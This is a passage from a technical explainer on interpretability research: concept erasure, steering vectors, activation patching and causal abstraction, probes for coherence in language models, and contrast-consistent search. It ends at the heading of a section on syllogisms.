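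## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe only reads activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the information it finds. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and compare the outputs. They can erase a concept, shift the activations along the concept's direction, or copy in activations from another text. Any of these changes can also alter the output for reasons unrelated to the concept, so each experiment needs its own controls.

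### Erasing a concept

If a concept lies along a single direction, given by the vector $u$ of length 1, subtracting the activation's component along it,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

leaves a linear probe nothing to read there. The model then continues from $h'$. If it gets worse at its task, it may have relied on the concept.

A single direction is rarely enough, because others usually carry some of the same information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore trained a linear probe, erased its directions, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no probe beat always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They applied it to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. BERT could see that word in its input, so it started at 94%. As a control,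 they erased equally many random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Word class, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Word class, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
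| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could detect phrase boundaries, but erasing that information didn't hurt the model's performance. This is good evidence that BERT doesn't need it in its last layer for this task, although it may have used it earlier. When the researchers hid the word from the model, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much erasure hurt performance, but with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

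For syntactic roles, the random directions did nearly as much damage as the real ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared INLP with two more economical methods. Mean projection erases one direction per label, the difference in means between that label and the rest. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations less than INLP does. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, with the result for random directions in brackets:

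| Method | Syntactic role | Word class, fine | Word class, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the directions it found for two of the three properties. But the random control for syntactic roles used 779 directions, and BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so it must have erased them completely. INLP therefore erased too much for this result to show whether BERT uses syntax. Mean projection and LEACE made syntactic roles almost undetectable by erasing only 41 directions, and their random controls were nearly harmless. Erasing syntactic roles with these methods caused a loss of 15 or 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. BERT seems to rely on this information, but much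 less than the original figures suggested.

Erasure can also remove properties that vary with the label, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, both studies gave the true labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output layer. After mean projection, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties. However, the retrained layer might have used the labels to make up for other lost information, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

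Researchers can also remove components of the model instead of directions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that were most essential for a property. Doing this for named entities raised the model's prediction loss by 4.22, the most of any property tested, and probe accuracy again predicted the increases poorly. Removing that many heads also removes other information.

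If erasing a concept has no effect, backup components may have taken over, as with the GPT-2 heads that supply a name. Later attention heads can also copy a concept erased at one token back in from another token. Probing the later layers can show whether the concept has returned.

### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a vector to the activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ is a direction for plural subjects, adding it after "The key to the cabinet" should make "are" more likely. This tests whether a change along $v$ is enough to alter the output, but a large enough change in almost any direction will alter it somehow.

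The usual control is a set of random directions of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. If the researcher tuned $\alpha$ for the concept direction, the random directions need the same tuning. They are still a weak control, because a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. In 768 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is about 0.04. A larger effect from $v$ than from random directions may therefore show only that the model uses $v$ in some way.

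A stricter comparison uses a direction for a matched concept, such as past tense, computed from similar sentences with the same method. The plural direction should turn "is" into "are" but not "was", and the tense direction should turn it into "was" but not "are". For validity, plausibility is the obvious matched concept.

Varying $\alpha$ gives a dose-response curve. If the model uses the subject's number encoded along $v$, a small positive $\alpha$ should shift the scores of "is" and "are" slightly, a larger one should shift them more, and a negative one should shift them the other way. An effect that appears only at strengths where the text also becomes incoherent probably results from general disruption.

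### Intervention success against coherence

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several steering methods on one scale. It tested linear probes, difference-in-means vectors, SAEs, the logit lens and the tuned lens on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. The lenses normally turn activations into token scores. To steer with them, the researchers raised one token's score above all the others and converted the scores back into an activation.

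The test used ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A Llama model scored the text for coherence, defined as grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model had written the text.

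All the probes classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy, but they steered the model poorly. Probes, difference-in-means vectors and SAEs needed larger edits than the lenses to work reasonably well. The lenses succeeded on about 50% to 60% of attempts while keeping coherence close to normal. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of the edits in the three models that could follow instructions.

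Strong edits produced repetitive text with every method. One logit-lens edit, 0.6 times as large as the original activation, produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, but an edit 0.7 times as large on another prompt produced little except the word "yoga". Both outputs count as successes if the only test is whether the word appears, so success rates mean little without the coherence scores.

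Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' weak performance to spurious correlations in the probes' training data. The success measure also favors the lenses, because a lens edit directly raises the score of the word "yoga", which the measure counts as success. A probe learns to detect that a text has already mentioned yoga, and the best direction for detecting this may not make the model produce the word. The lens edits were nearly perpendicular to the SAE edits, even when both worked. A probe that steers badly may still detect the concept correctly.

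*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the logit lens strongly predicts where steering works. If a concept is present in the activations but not aligned with the output, difference-in-means steering fails. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared coefficients relating SAE features to a model's answers with the effects of steering those features slightly. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effects, and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested.

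The ranking of steering methods isn't settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can outperform simple baselines with Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025. Even a definitive ranking would only show which edits best control a model's writing, not what the edited activations mean in the model's own computation.

### Copying activations from another run

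Activation patching doesn't require choosing a direction or a strength. Circuit searches patch single edges, but a researcher can also copy the whole residual stream at one token and layer from one run into another, such as from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet". Suppose the score of "are" minus the score of "is" is 3 in the plural run and −3 in the singular run. If the copy raises the singular run's difference to 2, it has closed 5/6 of the gap.

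Barez and colleagues explain that amnesic probing tests what happens when information is missing, while patching can test whether the copied activations are enough to produce a behaviour. Backups are less of a problem for this patching test, because restoring one input of an OR gate has an effect even when removing it doesn't.

Copying a vector from one run into another transfers everything that differs between the runs at that place, so the prompts should differ only in the concept. Before the first layer, copying the vector for "keys" is the same as editing the word in the prompt. Getting the same effect by copying the vector at "cabinet" in a middle layer is more informative, because attention must have brought the subject's number there. But it still doesn't show whether the model represents "plural subject" or, for example, "the next word is 'are'".

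### Replacing a 5 with a 7

To distinguish such possibilities, researchers write down an algorithm the model might use and predict what each replacement should do. For example, a model might solve $(2 + 3) \times 4$ by first computing the sum, 5, and then multiplying it by 4. To test this, researchers run the model on $(1 + 6) \times 9$, where the sum is 7, and copy the activations thought to contain the sum into the run on $(2 + 3) \times 4$, which is called an interchange intervention. If the model uses those activations as the sum, its answer should change from 20 to $7 \times 4 = 28$.

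Other contents would lead to different answers:

| What the copied activations contain | New calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 7 × 4 | 28 |
| The first number | (1 + 3) × 4 | 16 |
| The second number | (2 + 6) × 4 | 32 |
| The multiplier | 5 × 9 | 45 |
| The final answer | 63 | 63 |
| Nothing the model uses | (2 + 3) × 4 | 20 |

An answer of 28 is therefore much more informative than just any change from 20. The researcher should also copy from $(1 + 4) \times 9$, where the sum is also 5, and check that the answer stays at 20. A model that multiplies out the brackets, adding $2 \times 4$ and $3 \times 4$, never computes the 5, so none of its activations should pass these tests.

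Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. If every swap does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Swapping Texas for California in the Dallas example follows the same idea.

The value may not sit in separate neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates:

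$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ comes from the run being changed, $h_{\text{source}}$ from the other run, and $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $R$ until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a successful case. A small network was given two pairs of objects and learned to identify when both pairs matched or both differed. The proposed algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. Researchers couldn't find these intermediate results in sets of individual neurons, but they found them after rotating the activation space.

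### Activations the model never produces

Mixing two normal activations can create one that no text would produce. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$, which are both normal, gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. A later neuron that computes $\max(0,\ a + b - 1.5)$ outputs 0 everywhere in the circle but 0.5 at this new point, so any effect it has on the model's output is caused by the experiment and would not occur with normal activations.

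*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exhaustively swapping coordinates creates points outside the normal activations for almost any shape those activations can form. In its experiments, interventions using difference-in-means vectors, SAEs and DAS all moved activations away from their normal distribution, even in cases where the interventions had the expected effect on behaviour.

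This doesn't invalidate every result, because the shift may lie along directions that later layers ignore, or within a range where they respond in the same way. It is a problem when it activates a normally inactive pathway, particularly if that pathway happens to produce the predicted answer. Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim, since a shift that doesn't change the output may still change activations in the layers in between.

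Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training that keeps the new activations close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the shift from normal activations without lowering behavioural accuracy. In artificial tasks, a version applied only to the swapped directions improved results on unfamiliar inputs. Keeping activations close to normal makes hidden pathways less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the learned rotation has found a value the model computes.

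### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS originally allowed only rotations, but a model might store an intermediate value non-linearly. Allowing any reversible map $\phi$ in place of $R$ would cover such cases. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, for any network that solves a task perfectly and any algorithm for that task, some such map aligns the two. Passing the test would then no longer be evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

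The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every possible output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. In the model that multiplies out the brackets, for example, the activations for $(1 + 6) \times 9$ identify that input uniquely, so a flexible map can label them with the sum, 7, even though the model never adds 1 and 6. After the swap, the map has to turn "sum 7, everything else from $(2 + 3) \times 4$" back into an activation. It can return any unused activation from which the network outputs 28. The swap then always succeeds, because the map has done the addition.

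Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the two names. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model throughout its training, and it reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. In a separate experiment on the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached over 80% on a small random network, compared with 50% for guessing.

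Rotations gave more plausible results. On the Pythia model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only after full training. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task. Rotations may also miss non-linear information, while more flexible maps can find an algorithm that isn't there, and there is no agreed principle for how much flexibility to allow. Researchers had the same disagreement about how powerful a probe should be.

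### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments in philosophy that even a rock implements every computation if it is described in a contrived enough way. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but say that not every such claim explains something. A good explanation should predict what the system does on inputs that weren't used to find the map. For example, if a child uses the proposed algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

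One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map's test accuracy was low because it had learned about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency. Testing on new cases is a practical way to reject many false alignments, although it doesn't determine which maps to allow.

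Relying on linear maps may also be unsafe. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can combine a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with another that only affects the output. For example, a neuron added to a language model could be −2 when the subject is "man" and 2 when it is "woman", while no other part of the model uses its value. A second coordinate controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". Both subjects are singular, so the activations are $(-2, -1)$ for "man" and $(2, -1)$ for "woman".

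A rotation can use the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ as its coordinate. Replacing the man's value on it with the woman's adds $(2, 2)$ to his activation:

$$(-2, -1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1).$$

The model now writes "are" because the map used the gender neuron's value to change the verb coordinate. The neuron itself has no effect on anything, but the result makes it look as if the model chose the verb by the subject's gender.

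*Parasite Features* reports finding such combinations in real models with linear maps, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model uses an algorithm, even when the map is linear. Researchers can check for this problem by running the same search for an algorithm the model can't be using, such as one that picks "is" or "are" by gender. If that search also succeeds, high accuracy is not evidence for the algorithm they think the model uses. Running the search on an untrained copy of the model is a similar check.

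## How models represent coherence

A probe meant to detect valid reasoning may detect coherence instead. How serious this risk is depends on whether and how models encode coherence. Three recent studies looked for coherence in activations. Other research uses one kind of coherence as a training signal, by searching for a direction along which a model's answers are consistent with one another.

### Contradictions in short stories

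De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested six models on pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. In one incoherent story, Mary is a vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger. The coherent version changes only the passage about her diet, so that it fits what she orders. Eighteen of the pairs came from psychologists' research on human reading, and De Langis and colleagues wrote the other seven with help from Claude.

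The sentence about the order is word for word the same in both versions. A probe on its last token can therefore only tell them apart if attention has brought in something about the earlier passage. De Langis and colleagues trained linear probes on that token and on the last token of the story, and kept both versions of a story in the same fold. They also measured the sentence's perplexity and asked the models how coherent each story was. The table shows how accurately each measure separated the 50 stories:

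| Model | Probe, contradicting sentence | Probe, end of story | Perplexity of the sentence | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.880 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.942 | 0.817 | 0.880 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.707 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.845 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.772 | 0.737 |

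The paper concludes that the separation largely disappears by the end of the story, but this is true only of the smaller models. On 50 stories, an accuracy of 0.60 is about 1.4 standard errors above chance, while the two largest models still reach 0.82. Even a drop to chance wouldn't show that a model had lost the information, because at later tokens it could still retrieve the information from the contradicting sentence through attention, as de Langis and colleagues note. A more direct test would be to erase the information at that sentence and check whether the model's answers change.

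The models' own ratings separated the stories poorly. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. The last two models in the table write out a chain of thought before answering, but this sometimes led to false alarms. Qwen3 8B, for example, described it as odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

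De Langis and colleagues suggest that models can register incoherence internally without being able to report it. But their comparison of probes with the models' own ratings favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and chose which sentence to apply them to. One of the three rating instructions was also confusing because it used a scale from poor to high coherence to rate the story's quality.

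In some models, perplexity separated the stories about as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore detect that the sentence is unexpected, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. A good plot twist is unexpected too, but it doesn't make a story incoherent. To distinguish surprise from incoherence, researchers would need stories with a surprising event that doesn't contradict the rest of the story.

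### Violated settings and violated traits

In 15 of the pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, as when Tim wears old faded jeans to a formal restaurant. A model can recognise the second kind from general knowledge about restaurants, but it has to learn from the story that Mary is a vegetarian. De Langis and colleagues report that perplexity rose more for violated settings and that probes detected them more accurately. They suggest that models may rely more on knowledge of typical situations than on the story itself.

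The perplexity figures give little support to this. The table shows the averages for the 18 original pairs:

| Model | Setting, coherent → incoherent | Ratio | Trait, coherent → incoherent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 → 35.8 | 1.6 | 6.5 → 11.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.0 → 31.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 → 11.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4 → 25.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 → 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.5 → 27.6 | 1.9 | 6.1 → 13.3 | 2.2 |
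| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 39.8 → 84.3 | 2.1 | 12.1 → 22.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.7 → 49.8 | 2.1 | 9.7 → 16.8 | 1.7 |

The sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even when they were coherent, so a similar proportional rise in perplexity produced a larger absolute difference. The ratio is the more natural comparison because perplexity is an exponential of the average log-probability. By that measure, perplexity rose more for violated traits than for violated settings in two of the models. The difference in probe accuracy remains, but it comes from only 20 stories of one kind and 30 of the other.

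The comparison with people is also weak. Human readers spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both kinds of story (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds). But these averages don't show how much a contradiction slowed readers down in each kind, and the researchers had too little data to test that.

### Surprisal and coherence illusions

Surprisal measures how unexpected a single word is:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_{<i}).$$

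A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures surprisal on short Dutch stories in which "again" or "too" refers back to something earlier. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another. The next morning she "again ate an apple", which only makes sense if she had eaten an apple before.

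The stories come in four conditions. The first half of each condition's code shows whether the fruit Megan ate matches the final apple (MA) or not (MI), and the second half does the same for the fruit she didn't eat. The last two columns give the average surprisal, in bits, of "an apple" and the corresponding words in 35 other sets of stories. GEITje is a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo has 125 million.

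| Condition | Megan ate | Megan didn't eat | Coherent | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMA | apple | apple | yes | 3.55 | 5.58 |
| MAMI | apple | pear | yes | 4.68 | 7.15 |
| MIMA | pear | apple | no | 8.54 | 8.05 |
| MIMI | pear | pear | no | 17.39 | 13.28 |

This order held for all ten models in the study. The coherence illusion appears in MIMA, which is as incoherent as MIMI but has surprisal much closer to that of the coherent conditions. A misleading context therefore makes the text look far more coherent by this measure. Earlier eye-tracking experiments found a similar effect in Dutch readers, who read the critical words of incoherent stories faster when a distractor matched. Surprisal from both models also predicted how long readers looked at those words.

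The drop from MIMI to MIMA could come from repetition alone, because language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared. MAMI and MIMA make a better comparison, since both mention an apple once before. In GEITje, surprisal is 3.9 bits lower if Megan ate that apple, while mentioning an apple at all lowers it by 8.9 bits. For GPT-Neo, the figures are 0.9 and 5.2 bits. What Megan did affects surprisal in both models, but repeating the word affects it more.

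In a second experiment, a manager and an assistant each ate a piece of fruit, and the manager then "again ate an apple". GEITje's surprisal was 4.9 bits when only the manager had eaten an apple before and 8.5 bits when only the assistant had. GPT-Neo's surprisals were 9.4 and 9.5 bits, so it hardly distinguished the two cases. In the stories with "too", the Dutch-only models gave MAMI and MIMA similar surprisals.

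A version without "again" would be a useful control. If surprisal differed just as much in "Next morning, Megan ate an apple", the models might only be continuing a pattern in which Megan eats apples.

### Attention entropy, energy and ablated heads

Takmaz and colleagues also looked for a coherence mechanism inside the models. For each attention head, they measured the entropy of its attention at "again", which is low if the head attends to a few words and high if it attends to many. In a Dutch GPT-2, many heads in the later layers had different entropies in MIMA and MIMI. But at "again" the model hasn't processed the final "apple" yet, so neither text is incoherent. The difference can only come from the earlier sentences, which mention two kinds of fruit in MIMA and one in MIMI.

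The researchers then switched off the 25 heads with the largest differences. Surprisal stayed the same in MIMI but changed in the other three conditions. They take this as a sign that these heads track what "again" refers to. Switching off heads that simply copy earlier words would produce the same result, because MIMI is the only condition without an earlier apple to copy. The researchers also didn't test the effect of switching off 25 random heads for comparison.

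Another measure, called energy, comes from research on associative memory. If $q$ is the query at the current word and $k_1, \dots, k_N$ are the keys of the earlier words, the energy is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\,k_i \cdot q} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log N + \frac{1}{2}M^2,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $M$ is the length of the longest key. A good match between the query and an earlier word should give a low energy. At the final "apple", however, energy was generally lowest in MIMI, which has no earlier apple, and highest in MAMA, which has two. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that several matches raise the energy, but a second match makes the sum larger and so lowers the energy if nothing else changes. Energy therefore has little support as a measure of coherence so far.

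A linear probe on the GPT-2 model's last layer identified the condition with 71.88% accuracy, or 23 out of 32, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers picked the training step that did best on the test texts, which biases the figure upwards. The probe could also have identified the condition without detecting coherence, because the four conditions differ in which fruits the text has mentioned.

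### Impossible statements

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 4B using single statements instead of stories. Lee started with 17 familiar puzzles, such as "This sentence is false" and an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time. Each puzzle had three rewordings and one coherent control on a similar topic, such as an object that is red on one side only. The model had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined.

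Only 17 statements were coherent, so always answering "not coherent" would give an accuracy of 80%. Lee therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on coherent statements and the accuracy on the rest. Always answering "not coherent" gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The probes read the last token of the prompt, and Lee kept all five versions of a puzzle in the same fold.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
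|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 0.49 |
| Character sequences | 0.52 |
| Number of tokens | 0.54 |
| Probe, embedding | 0.50 |
| Probe, layer 12 | 0.69 |
| Probe, layer 18 | 0.79 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.76 |
| Model's own answers | 0.67 |

The peak at layer 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. A permutation test that shuffled the labels within each puzzle gave a p-value of 0.0175 after correction for the 35 depths tested. The exact height of the peak is much less certain, because getting one more of the 17 controls right would raise balanced accuracy by 0.03. The starting value of 0.50 isn't informative, because every prompt probably ended with the same token.

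A larger problem, which Lee acknowledges, is that every coherent statement was a control and every other statement was a puzzle or a rewording of one. The probe might therefore detect that a statement resembles a well-known philosophical puzzle. The word baseline would probably not detect this resemblance, because it was trained on fewer than 85 short statements, while the model's training text included far more philosophy.

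Twelve of the 68 statements in the "not coherent" group were only underdetermined. One was about a ship whose planks have all been replaced and which someone claims is still the same ship. This raises a question about identity but isn't a contradiction. A probe trained to group the ship with "This sentence is false" learns something broader than impossibility. The model also used "paradox" broadly, applying it to 58 of the 85 statements, including 8 of the 17 coherent controls. A new test could separate impossibility from familiarity by including coherent statements about famous puzzles and newly invented contradictions about everyday objects.

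### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true without the true-or-false labels that all the earlier probes needed. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on one simple kind of coherence, which is that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

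The researchers turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and save the activations at the last token. From each activation they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't just detect the words "Yes" and "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

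$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The total loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. The trained probe's answer is "yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

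Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS still reached 83.8%.

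### A perfect probe for any classification

The case for CCS assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every two-way classification of the questions does. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains the letter "z". Define a probe by

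$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency loss is then

$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = \big[h(q) - h(q)\big]^2 = 0.$$

The confidence loss is also zero, because one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is always 0. The probe's answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(q) + 1 - (1 - h(q))\big] = h(q),$$

so it answers "yes" to exactly the questions that contain a "z", with a perfect loss.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to agree with $h$ by replacing both probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever its answer disagrees. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same if it is corrected to treat probabilities near 1 like those near 0.

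These theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such rule or that training will find it. CCS answers "yes" when $p(x^+)$ is greater than $p(x^-)$, and for a linear probe this comparison depends only on the difference between the two activations. The letter "z" appears in both texts, so a direction that encodes only its presence adds nothing to that difference. For a linear probe to base its answer on the letter, the activations would have to encode a combination of the letter and the final word.

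Farquhar and colleagues found that such combinations occur. They made a pair from each film review, with one copy ending in "positive" and the other in "negative", then added "Banana" to half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. In many runs, it instead identified the added word perfectly.

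When the prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. It may not have represented her opinion as such, because it could have made the same predictions by detecting whether the word she used matched the one at the end of the text.

### Repairs and successors

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested what each part of the CCS loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama 2 7B, the confidence loss alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%. The consistency loss, which expresses the logical relation between a statement and its negation, gave only 60% to 70% on its own.

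The consistency loss can be low along directions where activations hardly vary, even if those directions don't separate the two texts of a pair. Suppose the texts score 1 and −0.9 along one direction, and 0.02 and 0.03 along another. The first direction clearly puts them on opposite sides, but the second has the lower consistency loss because both probabilities are close to 0.5. The confidence loss compensates by favouring directions with a lot of variation, whether or not they are related to truth.

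Schouten and Bloem instead look for a direction $\theta$ along which the sum of each pair's activations is small compared with the activations themselves. In the example, the sum is a tenth of the larger score along the first direction and more than the larger score along the second. Finding the best direction becomes an eigenproblem, which can be solved without random starting weights. Accuracy was similar to CCS's but no longer varied from run to run.

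This repair doesn't determine which feature the pairs isolate. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the original CCS reached only 54%. On SNLI, which is about the same kind of relation, it reached 71% or 85%, depending on the token. Schouten and Bloem attribute unreliable results like these to pairs that fail to isolate a single feature.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses distracting features by clustering the pairs' activations and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters in the earlier example were the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs, this would remove the average difference between them. It would also remove information about the right answers if the clusters correlated with them.

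A newer method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole dataset at once by searching for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on small sets of these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones. But labels that follow a prominent feature other than truth could be just as easy to predict from one another.

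Canavan and colleagues tested several methods, including a probe trained on easy labelled statements and CCS, which is related to internal coherence maximization but needs less compute. One dataset paired political statements with a prompt about whether each was factually correct, but most methods separated the statements by political leaning instead. Performance also dropped when nearly all training examples had the same label, or when the data included questions without an objective answer. No method was reliable under these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly.

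CCS also depends on how researchers build the pairs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that it needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. For validity, researchers could end each argument with "Is this argument valid? Yes" and "Is this argument valid? No". If the activations separated believable conclusions from unbelievable ones more strongly than valid arguments from invalid ones, CCS would probably find believability instead, and its loss would not reveal the mistake.

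## Separating logical validity from plausibility

In ordinary writing, valid arguments usually have believable conclusions, so a probe for validity could score well by detecting plausibility. Evans and colleagues described in 1983 how people also often accept an invalid syllogism (an argument with two premises about three categories) because they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same bias in language models, minor on simple inference questions and significant on syllogisms.

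### A crossed set of syllogisms

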